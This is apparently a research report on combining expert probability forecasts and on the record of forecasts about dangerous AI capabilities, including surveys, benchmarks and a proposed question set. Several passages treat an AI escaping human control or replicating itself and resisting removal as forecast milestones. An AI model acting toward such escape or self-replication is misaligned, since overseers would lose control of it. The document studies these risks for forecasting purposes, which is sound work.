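Averaging experts' probabilities produces a *linear pool*. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) traces the method to at least 1961. The average can be weighted, but the simplest version weights all experts equally. When experts give probabilities for whole orders, the pair probabilities and the grid of places can be averaged in the same way, because both are sums of the order probabilities.

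Suppose three experts give an event chances of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, and it happens. The pool is 0.6, which has a Brier score of 0.4² = 0.16. The experts' own scores are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.36, an average of 0.207. The pool does better than the average because of this identity:

score of the pool = average score of the members − average squared distance of the members from the pool

The last term is (0.3² + 0.1² + 0.2²) ÷ 3 = 0.047, and 0.207 − 0.047 = 0.16. A squared distance can't be negative, so the pool never scores worse than its members do on average. The gain would also be 0.047 if the event did not happen. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2024) proves the same kind of result for the RPS and the CRPS, where the gain also equals a measure of the members' disagreement.

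This guarantee is modest. The expert who said 0.9 did much better than the pool, although nobody could have known beforehand which expert that would be. If all the experts give the same wrong answer, pooling their answers does not correct it.

Averaging experts' dates can also distort the order. Suppose one expert predicts B in 2027 and C in 2028, and another predicts C in 2030 and B in 2033. The average dates are 2030 for B and 2029 for C, which puts C first even though the experts are evenly split, because the second expert predicted a wider gap. For forecasts that give a range of dates, the equivalent method is to average the dates by which each expert gives the event a particular chance, such as 50%. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) notes that this gives a narrower forecast than the linear pool. However, it can distort the order in the same way.

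Pooling experts' dates separately for each capability can also lose information about the order, as separate date forecasts do for a single forecaster. If one expert predicts B in 2027 and C in 2028, and another predicts B in 2032 and C in 2033, both are certain that B comes first. Treating the pooled dates for B and C as independent gives B only a 0.75 chance of coming first. Organisers should therefore work out each expert's order probabilities first, then average them.

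### Sharpening the pool

Forecasts are *calibrated* if events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. A pool of calibrated forecasts tends to be underconfident because it averages the experts' conclusions without combining their evidence. Suppose two experts initially think B and C are equally likely to come first. Each then finds an independent piece of evidence that raises the chance for B to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. The pool also gives B a 70% chance, but someone with both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds to get 49 to 9, or an 84% chance.

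Sharpening corrects for this by moving the pooled probability away from 50%. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) describes one method, the beta-transformed linear pool, which passes the pooled probability through a curve with two adjustable numbers. If both are 1, the probability stays the same. If both are 2, a pooled probability of p becomes 3p² − 2p³, so 0.70 becomes 0.78 and 0.60 becomes 0.65.

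The case for sharpening depends on the experts having different evidence and being calibrated. If both had read the same report, 0.70 would already be the right answer. According to *Forecast combinations*, the calibration of a pool depends on the number of forecasts, how overconfident they are and how much they disagree about the central value. Overconfident experts may produce a pool that needs no sharpening, because averaging has already offset their overconfidence.

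Sharpening also removes the pool's guarantee. In the earlier example, it would move the pool from 0.60 to 0.648. If the event happened, the score would improve from 0.16 to 0.12. If it did not, the score would be 0.42, worse than the members' average of 0.41.

Sharpening the probability of each pair separately can also make the probabilities inconsistent. In the cycle above, the three pair probabilities were two-thirds each. The same curve would raise each of them to 0.74, for a total of 2.22. But at most two of the three statements can be true, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 2. One can avoid this by sharpening the probabilities of whole orders instead, raising each to a power above 1 and rescaling them to add up to 1.

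Without a record to estimate how much to sharpen the pool, the plain version is the safer default. Organisers who think their experts have separate evidence could publish a sharpened version alongside it.

### Experiments on remembering an order

Psychologists have tested whether groups are better than individuals at putting things in order. In 2009 Steyvers, Lee and colleagues, in *The Wisdom of Crowds in the Recollection of Order Information*, gave 78 students at the University of California, Irvine 17 lists of ten items. About half the lists involved time, such as the order of US presidents or of film releases, and others covered things like city populations. The students worked alone, dragging the items into order on a screen. The researchers then merged their rankings in several ways and counted the pairs in the wrong order, out of 45:

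| Ranking | Wrong pairs, on average | Share of pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 22.5 | 50% |
| Average student | 13.3 | 70% |
| Most common ranking | 9.7 | 79% |
| Best student over all 17 lists | 7.8 | 83% |
| Borda count | 7.5 | 83% |
| Each of two statistical models | 7.3 | 84% |

The merged rankings did slightly better than the best student, whom the researchers could identify only after marking the answers. For presidents, the average student had 7.5 pairs in the wrong order, and the Borda count had 3. The most common ranking was unreliable, because on eight of the lists no two students gave the same ranking.

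One model assumes that each item has a position on a scale and that people perceive this position with some error. The other assumes that there is a central ranking and that people are less likely to give a ranking the more pairs it orders differently from the central one. Both models allow for students who are just guessing. Without that allowance, the second model's best estimate would be the Kemeny ranking. The Borda count did nearly as well as either model, so the choice of method mattered much less than combining people's rankings at all.

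Everyone in these experiments ranked every item, but an expert on viruses may have no opinion about cyber capabilities. *The wisdom of the crowd with partial rankings* (2024) extends the scale model to cases where each person ranks only some of the items.

### When the events lie in the future

Lee, Steyvers and Miller (2014), in *A Cognitive Model for Aggregating People's Rankings*, included four lists whose order nobody yet knew. Students predicted the final rankings of American football teams and of basketball teams in two conferences, and the order in which contestants would leave a television show. Most students did little better than chance, but the scale model's rankings were always among the best, and for football the model beat every student. The Borda count did fairly well, but worse than the model on all four lists.

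The model may have had an advantage because it gives more weight to people whose answers agree with the emerging group ranking. This helps when most people are nearly guessing and a few are not. In an earlier experiment with 70 students, *Inferring Expertise in Knowledge and Prediction Ranking Tasks* (Lee, Steyvers and colleagues, 2012) compared this measure of expertise with the students' own ratings. For football, the measure had a correlation of 0.72 with accuracy, while the students' confidence in their answers had a correlation of only 0.34. The researchers did not need to know the final ranking to calculate the measure.

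In *A Wisdom of the Crowd Approach to Forecasting*, Turner and Steyvers propose related models for cases where people give probabilities of future events. The models also allow for differences in skill and correct systematic distortions in the probabilities.

Football fans can learn from last season which teams are strong, so knowledgeable fans tend to agree for a good reason. AI experts have no comparable record of dangerous capabilities to learn from. If they agree, they may know something, or they may all have read the same influential essay. According to the 2012 paper, its method will probably fail if most people share a false belief or if several different answers are justified. Four prediction tasks, all about games, are also too few to show how well any method would predict technology.

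### What weather centres do

Weather forecasters also combine sources that disagree. They run several computer models of the atmosphere, each many times from slightly different starting conditions. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (Cunen, Roksvåg and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of the first hard freeze of autumn at 103 places in and around Norway. On October 1, a forecaster there has about 50 runs from the start of September and 11 newer runs that go only as far as November 15.

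The forecaster first turns each set into a probability that the freeze will have happened by each date, treating runs that end without a freeze as right-censored. The forecaster then combines the two sets. Older studies often gave every source equal weight, while newer ones usually estimate the weights from past forecasts and outcomes.

Past outcomes can also correct errors that the models share. One of the methods in the paper converts each model's probability to a position on the normal curve, takes a weighted average and then applies two corrections:

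F = Φ[(w × z₁ + (1 − w) × z₂ − μ) ÷ σ]

Here z₁ and z₂ are the positions, w is the weight of the first model, and Φ converts the result back to a probability. μ shifts the combined forecast earlier or later, and σ narrows or widens it. Suppose both models give a 50% chance of a freeze by October 20, but such forecasts have usually been too early. Setting μ to 0.25 and σ to 1 lowers the chance to 40%.

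Another method in the paper suits sources whose forecasts extend to different dates. For each date, it calculates the weighted share of runs that freeze on that date, counting only runs that are still going and have not yet frozen. A run that stops on November 15 therefore doesn't affect the shares for later dates. The same approach would work for a panel in which some experts forecast AI capabilities only to 2028 and others to 2040.

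### Why a few arrivals can't supply the weights

A forecaster of Norwegian freezes can learn weights for combining forecasts from data on many places and autumns, but OpenAI's four announced thresholds provide only five pairs worth scoring, and the arrival of one capability settled the order of three of those pairs.

Suppose one expert gets 70% of pairs right in the long run and another gets 60%. If they judge five independent pairs, the better expert has a better record only 50% of the time, and a worse one 25% of the time. With 100 pairs, the better expert has a better record about 92% of the time. A panel of 30 independent experts who are all right 60% of the time has a 91% chance of including at least one who gets all five pairs right by luck. The review *Forecast verification* mentions the same difficulty in meteorology, where samples of rare events are often too small to give much confidence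 in the results.

Mistaken weights can do more harm than correct ones do good. Young gives the best weight for a vote between two options as log(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is how often the expert is right. In his example, two members of a committee are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. Each of the better two should get about 5.4 times as many votes as each of the others. The consequences for the committee, if its members judge independently, are these:

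| Weights | Chance that the committee is right |
|---|---|
| Correct weights | 93% |
| Equal weights | 88% |
| Extra votes given by mistake to two of the weaker members | 80% |

The formula also fails on short records. An expert who has been right five times out of five would have a p of 1 and therefore an infinite weight.

Equal weights are therefore a sensible starting point. Krüger derives conditions under which they are the best choice for scores such as the Brier score. A panel can adjust the weights slightly by treating each expert as if they had also judged 20 earlier pairs with the panel's average accuracy. If that average is 65%, an expert who got five out of five right has an estimated accuracy of (5 + 13) ÷ 25 = 72% and gets about 1.5 times the weight of an average member.

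Related questions can provide more evidence of each expert's forecasting skill. Experts could forecast AI test scores, release dates and other results that arrive within months, as members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel do. Fifty such forecasts would provide better evidence of general forecasting skill than forecasts about five pairs of capabilities. But someone who predicts test scores well may know little about what slows down the development of a biological weapon, so the experts' weights should stay fairly close to equal.

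### A ranking by severity is not a forecast of order

The largest recent panel on AI risk, the 272 experts of *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, did not forecast an order of capabilities, although it is easy to misread its results that way. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts rated 24 risks by the harm they might do by 2030, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). These were the five most severe if nobody takes further precautions:

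| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

A catastrophe here means, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. "Dangerous capabilities" is a single item that covers weapons development, persuasion, cyberattack, AI development and self-proliferation, among others. These five capabilities, which an order forecast might compare, are therefore all in the same row.

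Severity combines the chance that something happens with the damage it does, so separate rows would not have solved the problem. Suppose dangerous cyber capabilities have a 90% chance of appearing by 2030 and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if they do, while dangerous biological capabilities have a 40% chance of appearing and a 50% chance of causing one. The overall chance of catastrophe is then 9% for cyber and 20% for biology, so biology ranks higher even though the cyber capabilities will probably appear first.

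Severity also depends on what people do about a risk. When the experts assumed practical, cost-effective precautions, their estimated chance of catastrophe fell to 7% for competitive dynamics but only to 11% for power centralisation. Such precautions could make a capability less harmful without changing when it arrives.

The wording of the question also affects the ranking. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th by severity but eighth when the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most. The authors suggest that the experts may have picked prominent risks outside their expertise. A panel forecasting the order of capabilities should therefore ask about order directly, with a fixed threshold for each capability and a probability for each pair.

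The Delphi method would suit an expert panel. Some disagreements come from different readings of a threshold, and discussion can clear those up. But experts who have read each other's answers are no longer independent, so organisers should keep the first-round forecasts as well as the final ones.

### Experts who share sources

A large panel can contain much less information than its size suggests. Young considers 100 people who each have a 60% chance of being right and who vote 55 to 45. If they judge independently, the majority has a 98% chance of being right. If they instead form 20 groups of five, and everyone in a group repeats the same source, the vote is effectively 11 to 9 and the chance falls to 69%.

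For numerical forecasts, statisticians describe the overlap by the correlation ρ between two experts' errors. If n equally good experts all have the same correlation with each other, their average is as accurate as that of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent experts. With a correlation of 0.3, a panel of 30 is worth 3.1 independent experts and a panel of 272 is worth 3.3. Nobody has measured this correlation for forecasts of the order of capabilities, so 0.3 is only an example. But if it's anywhere near that, organisers would gain more from finding one expert with different evidence than from adding a hundred with the same.

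One way to avoid counting the same evidence several times is to ask experts what their forecasts rely on, average the forecasts within each group that shares a source, and then average the groups. Suppose six experts rely on the same study and give B a 0.8 chance of appearing before C, while two others with their own evidence give 0.5 and 0.3. The plain average is 0.70, and the average of the three groups is 0.53. The group average can give the six experts too little weight, since agreement among six people who have each checked a study carefully is stronger evidence than one person's judgment, so the best estimate is probably between the two averages.

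Organisers can also ask the experts to predict each other's answers. Suppose 30% of a panel says cyber will come first, but the panel expected only 15% to say so. The minority may have information that the others lack. If the majority had that information, they would probably have expected more people to choose cyber.

### When to keep schools of thought apart

Some experts disagree because they have different theories of how AI develops. Suppose half a panel gives biology a 0.70 chance of arriving before cyber and the other half gives it 0.10. The pooled forecast is 0.40, just above the 0.375 threshold above which the government in the worked decision should start with biology. That makes the choice look close, although neither half thinks it is. A government that trusts both halves equally and has to decide today should still use 0.40. But if it can wait, it would do better to look for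 evidence about which theory is right.

Separate forecasts also show how to learn from which capability arrives first. For example, one school might think laboratory work will hold biology back. It gives cyber a 0.8 chance of coming first and, if cyber does, gives biology a 0.2 chance of coming before self-improvement. A second school might think general reasoning ability matters most. It gives cyber a 0.2 chance of coming first and, if cyber does, gives biology a 0.9 chance of coming before self-improvement.

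If cyber comes first, the laboratory school should now get four times the weight of the other school, because it gave that result four times the probability that the other school did. The chance that biology comes before self-improvement is then 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.34. Equal weights would give 0.55. A pool of whole orders makes this adjustment automatically, but a published list of pooled pair probabilities doesn't contain enough information to make it.

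Lee, Steyvers and Miller noticed a possible second cluster in one of their tasks, on film release dates, and suggested a model with several underlying rankings instead of one. In a small panel, though, clusters can easily appear by chance. Organisers should report schools separately if they can describe them before seeing the forecasts, and if the experts give different reasons as well as different numbers. They should also publish the overall pool, because a planner with no view on the theories still needs one number.

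## How forecasts of dangerous capabilities have done

Few forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities have come due, and nearly all of those predicted whether something would happen by a deadline. They can still show whether people expected some capabilities too early and others too late, which is the kind of error that makes a predicted order wrong.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The most relevant test is a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 respondents (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). The organisers recruited respondents through X, a mailing list and their own networks. Some well-known AI researchers shared their forecasts, so their followers may also have taken part.

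Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later analysed the results. About 73% of respondents reported some professional or academic experience in AI, but 80% of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Because respondents were mostly junior and already expected fast progress, their median answers may not match those of AI experts in general.

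Four of the questions were about OpenAI's risk ratings. OpenAI then rated its models Low, Medium, High or Critical in four categories, and respondents gave the chance that each rating would rise by the end of 2025:

| Category | Rise | Median chance | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model autonomy | Low to Medium | 65% | Yes | 0.1225 |
| Cybersecurity | Low to Medium | 60% | Yes | 0.1600 |
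| Persuasion | Medium to High | 40% | Void | |
| Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to High | 30% | Yes | 0.4900 |

The persuasion question was void because OpenAI had dropped the category. The other three forecasts have a mean Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored at 50% each. The biology forecast accounts for nearly two thirds of their combined score.

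The result depends heavily on how the organisers resolved the biology question. In May 2025 they expected to void it as well, because OpenAI's new framework tracked biology differently, but they later resolved it as a yes. If they had voided it, the mean would have been 0.14. They would have resolved it as a no if they had required OpenAI to find that a model definitely met the threshold, because OpenAI's High designation in biology that year was a precaution. The mean would then have been 0.12, and the same three forecasts would have had a skill of 0.50 instead of −0.03.

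### Reading an order into the answers

The median chance was highest for autonomy, followed by cyber and then biology, and the ratings rose in that order. OpenAI's o3-mini reached Medium in autonomy at the end of January 2025, its Deep Research agent reached Medium in cyber in February, and High in biology followed in July. The forecasts therefore get a perfect 2AFC score for order, although their Brier score is worse than guessing. If each rating had a constant and independent chance of rising, the medians would give this order a probability of about one third, twice that of a random guess.

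The respondents don't deserve credit for predicting the order, though, because autonomy and cyber only had to rise from Low to Medium, while biology had to rise from Medium to High. Someone who thought all three fields were advancing at the same pace could reasonably have put biology last for that reason alone. Using the same level for both fields puts biology ahead of cyber, since OpenAI treated a model as High in biology about seven months before it did so in cyber.

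All the questions also had the same deadline, so the answers put few limits on the order in which the capabilities could appear. If we don't assume independence, the chance that autonomy precedes cyber could be anywhere from 5% to 100%. And each median covers only one question, so the three together might not match any respondent's view of the order.

### Why they missed on cyber and biology

Respondents also predicted the best scores on five benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models:

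| Benchmark | What it tests | Score given to respondents | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research tasks | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Hacking-competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

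Most of these forecasts were good, and Cybench was the biggest miss. Its top score rose 47 points, when the median forecast implied 27. SWE-bench Verified rose less than expected, by 26 points when the forecast implied 33. Errors in opposite directions like these can reverse a predicted order.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the Cybench miss, based on the few dozen respondents who gave reasons. Some noted that the test was hard but did not extrapolate from past scores. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because these would attract scrutiny. Respondents also started from a score of 35%, and Binksmith and colleagues learned only later that a US government institute had already measured 45%. Adding the same expected gain to 45% would have given a forecast of 72%, halving the error.

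The final figure is also somewhat noisy. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who came third in the survey, notes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that Anthropic ran its model on only 39 of the 40 Cybench tasks, and the model solved 32.

A model could meet OpenAI's old High threshold for biology either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by meaningfully helping someone with basic training create a threat. Many respondents argued that new kinds of threat would be hard to develop, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But helping a non-expert was enough to meet the threshold, and the respondents underestimated how much a model could do that. Some also expected OpenAI to play down its ratings, but that would have affected the cyber and autonomy forecasts just as much, so it can't explain why the biology forecasts did worst.

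### Biology tests and biology laboratories

In a larger study, specialists made the same underestimate. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. The median respondent predicted that AI would not match the best of five teams of virologists on a test about fixing failed virology experiments until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then arranged this comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached that level in April 2025.

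In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI passed the test. Although these experts thought the capability mattered this much, their forecasts of when AI would pass were off by at least five years.

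Forecasters made the opposite mistake about laboratory work. The nonprofit Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models from mid-2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. They had eight weeks to complete three tasks needed to reconstruct a virus: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compare the results with forecasts from 77 people:

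| Novices completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters expected AI to help novices more than it did in the trial. The difference between the two groups of novices was not statistically significant, so the trial doesn't show that AI made people worse at the tasks. Virologists knew the work best but made the least accurate forecasts, although there were only 17 of them. After seeing the results, the forecasters predicted that repeating the trial with newer models would give a success rate with AI of 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

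*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that people with limited training in biology could perform at or above expert level on computer-based tasks with help from AI.

Specialists therefore predicted success on a written test years too late and practical help in a laboratory too early. Biology could come before or after cyber in the order, depending on which of these the threshold describes. A forecaster who moved biology to the front after hearing that experts had underestimated AI in biology would be wrong to do so if the threshold required success in the laboratory.

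### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute has also scored a much broader set of predictions. In 2022 it brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of those questions had known answers.

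Forecasters had been too pessimistic about AI. These are the average probabilities they gave to what happened on four AI questions:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

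Forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The tendency to underestimate progress therefore seems to be specific to AI, and a planner can't correct for it by assuming that forecasters are always too cautious about technology.

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of the current trend. These rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. There was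 weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

This suggests comparing order forecasts with a harder baseline than one that treats every order as equally likely. A scorer could extend the recent trend for each capability, see which reaches its threshold first, and check whether the experts' forecasts were more accurate than this extrapolation.

The institute also found correlations close to zero between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about risks this century. So the tournament does not show that any one camp in the debate about AI risk deserves more trust in its long-range forecasts.

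More recent comparisons again mostly show AI capabilities arriving earlier than forecast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. The most dramatic error was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. An error that large would move a capability past nearly all the others in a predicted order.

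### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute now runs a panel called LEAP that regularly puts new questions to AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Three recent rounds are relevant to dangerous capabilities.

The first survey covered AI research and ran in November and December 2025. One question was about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a very hard programming test that the Forecasting Research Institute treats as a sign of whether AI could help improve itself. In the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented that the test set had only 15 problems, so a 33% score meant solving five, but Todd puts the best score at 53% by the end of 2025.

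In the April and May 2026 round, panellists forecast METR's time horizon, which is the time a human expert needs for a software task that a model can do 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts between 3 and 3.5 hours for the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

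The third round, in May and June 2026, was about harm. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would drive an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and superforecasters gave 70%. Both groups thought that such an event, if it happens, is as likely to come by the end of 2035 as after it. Forecasters most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Fewer expected it to come from military systems, and fewer still from deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

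On the other harm questions, experts gave separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress. Losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected them to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The median expert also put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 that kills more than 10% of humanity at 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid.

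These answers, like the severity ratings of the 272 experts, are about harm rather than when capabilities appear, so they shouldn't be read as a forecast that cyber capabilities will come before weapons capabilities. Cybercrime losses also grow for reasons that have little to do with a model crossing a threshold. Many panellists gave written reasons that pointed to fraud with faked voices and personalised messages, which is closer to persuasion than to breaking into networks.

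### Has anyone forecast an order?

None of the results so far includes a probability that one dangerous capability will arrive before another. The next AI Digest survey, which closed in January 2026, covered benchmark scores, revenues, uplift (how much AI helps people) and public opinion, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The answers will show whether forecasters have learned from their miss on Cybench. But they cover only a single year, so deriving an order from them presents the same problem as with the 2025 survey.

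*AI 2027*, an earlier scenario connected with the same group, comes closer to forecasting an order. In Epoch AI's summary of the scenario, automated AI research causes a surge in capabilities, which then brings a range of other risks. This puts AI research near the front, but the scenario describes the path its authors thought most likely and gives no probability for the order.

Cotra's predictions for 2026, on Planned Obsolescence, include both numbers and a sequence. She gave these chances for the end of the year:

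- 10% that AI research is almost fully automated, meaning that the leading company could dismiss its whole technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its rate of progress.
- 5% that one AI system beats the world's best expert in every field.
- 2.5% that AI systems and their machines could survive and multiply without humans.
- 0.5% that some AI systems escape human control for good.

She also said that the main route to the second milestone is automated AI research in mid-2026 followed by very rapid improvement in AI, and that the third would probably follow from something near the second. This is the clearest statement of an order in any of these forecasts, and it includes a mechanism. But she didn't say how probable this route is, and that can't be worked out from her numbers alone. If none of the four milestones happens by 31 December, her mean Brier score will be an excellent 0.003,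 but her view about the order will still be untested.

### How much one history can show

Suppose someone had published a full order and turned out to be right. How impressed we should be depends first on how easily a guess could have done the same. Among 421 people who guess at random, about this many would succeed:

| Capabilities | Possible orders | Chance of guessing right | Lucky guessers among 421 |
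|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 6 | 16.7% | 70 |
| Four | 24 | 4.2% | 18 |
| Five | 120 | 0.8% | 3 or 4 |

Even with five capabilities, if the 421 forecasters all guessed at random, there would be a 97% chance that at least one got the whole order right. Journalists would probably ask that person for more predictions.

The same reasoning applies to a forecaster we choose in advance. Suppose one forecaster in ten has insight and gets the full order right half the time, while the rest guess. If our forecaster orders three capabilities correctly, the chance that they have insight rises from 10% to 25%. If they order five correctly, it rises to 87%, though even a forecaster with insight would probably get a list that long right less than half the time.

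With OpenAI's four dated thresholds, whose definitions allow only 12 orders, a guesser's chance is one in 12 instead of one in 24.

Counting pairs makes the sample look larger than it is. Five capabilities make ten pairs, but the pairs are not independent. A random order gets at least eight of them right 11.7% of the time, compared with 5.5% for ten separate coin tosses. A scorer who used the coin-toss figure would too often mistake a lucky guess for skill.

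The companies' histories are not independent evidence, because developers hire from one another, read one another's research and buy similar chips. Their safety policies are also similar, and a company may find it easier to announce that its model has crossed a threshold after a competitor has done so. In biology, OpenAI made such an announcement 56 days after Anthropic. If three developers' results had a correlation of 0.7 (an invented figure), they would count as only 1.25 independent developers under the formula for experts who share sources.

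### Getting more from the same few years

One remedy is to ask about smaller steps. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments that cover AI milestones 6 to 24 months away and track each forecaster's accuracy. It cites as a precedent a US intelligence tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015 and identified people and methods that did much better than the baseline. It also says that nobody yet knows how to extend these methods to long-range questions.

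More steps produce more possible orders. Three levels in each of three fields make nine milestones and 36 pairs. The definitions fix the order of levels within each field, which settles nine pairs and leaves 27, with 1,680 possible orders overall. A forecaster who got most of those 27 pairs right would deserve attention. However, a forecaster could do well on the small steps by following recent trends and still be wrong about a threshold that depends on a new obstacle, such as slow laboratory work.

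Benchmark scores make convenient small steps because they are public, numerical and frequent. Respondents to the AI Digest survey also predicted them better than they predicted OpenAI's ratings. But a benchmark can measure something easier than the dangerous capability. For example, AI matched the best virologists on a written test in the same year that it gave novices no measurable help in a laboratory.

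Scores on different benchmarks also tend to rise together. Epoch AI suggests that scores in mathematics, computer use and programming may reflect one underlying ability. If so, the order in which they reach chosen levels depends mostly on how hard the organisers made each level, as with the unequal steps in OpenAI's ratings. Organisers could reduce this problem by first asking a trial group when it expects various levels to be reached, then choosing levels with similar expected dates. Forecasters would then find it hard to guess the order from the difficulty of the tests alone.

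Some benchmarks are unsuitable for dating when a capability appeared. Epoch AI notes that OSWorld's operators changed most of its tasks in July 2025, in the middle of the forecast period, and that a tenth of its tasks rely on live websites. A score of 60% in June is therefore not comparable to the same score in August, because the test had changed.

Comparing several developers can also show whether an order holds for AI in general or reflects one company's habits. Google reported its early warning for cyber before the one for biology, while OpenAI acted on biology first. If an outside laboratory gave every developer's models the same tests and the same order kept appearing, a company's caution could not explain it. For the reasons above, this agreement would still add much less evidence than the number of developers suggests.

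### A question set that could be scored

A useful set would combine near milestones, which give results soon, with the distant thresholds that planners care about. The one below is only a sketch, and organisers would have to check on opening day that no model had already passed any of the levels:

| Capability | Near milestone, by 30 June 2028 | Far milestone, by 31 December 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | A repeat of the Active Site trial finds that AI significantly raises novices' success | OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology, in its April 2025 wording |
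| Cyber | An outside laboratory sees a model break into one fully hardened target | The same laboratory sees a model break into ten within a month |
| Persuasion | In a preregistered trial, AI changes more opinions than professional campaigners do | Google's threshold for harmful manipulation, in its September 2025 wording |
| Autonomous replication | A model completes every step of copying itself in a sealed test | A model keeps its copies running for 30 days in a sealed test while defenders try to remove them |
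| AI research | METR's 80% time horizon reaches 40 hours | OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, in its April 2025 wording |

Each column has ten pairs, so forecasters would answer 20 questions of the form "Which comes first?" The possible answers are the first capability, the second, or neither by the deadline. Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities of 0.25 to biology, 0.45 to cyber and 0.30 to neither, and cyber comes first. The squared errors add up to 0.25² + 0.55² + 0.30² = 0.455. Giving the three answers equal probabilities would score 0.667, so the forecast has a skill of 1 − 0.455/0.667 = 0.32.

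The third answer mixes timing with order, so organisers should also ask for the chance that each milestone arrives by the end of each year. This would make it easy to recognise someone who gets every date wrong but correctly predicts which capability comes first. It would also prevent a near miss on a date from counting twice, as it can under the double penalty.

Earlier surveys show why forecasting questions need careful wording. LEAP panellists forecast when a major government would restrict the release of an AI system. Shortly after that survey closed, the US government suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count because the company had already released them. A reader of *Introducing LEAP* also objected to a reported 28% chance of slow AI progress. The panellists had given the chance that the slow scenario would match reality *best* out of three, which is a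 weaker claim, and the institute agreed to correct its report. Having outside judges apply each company's original wording would prevent another void question like the one on persuasion.

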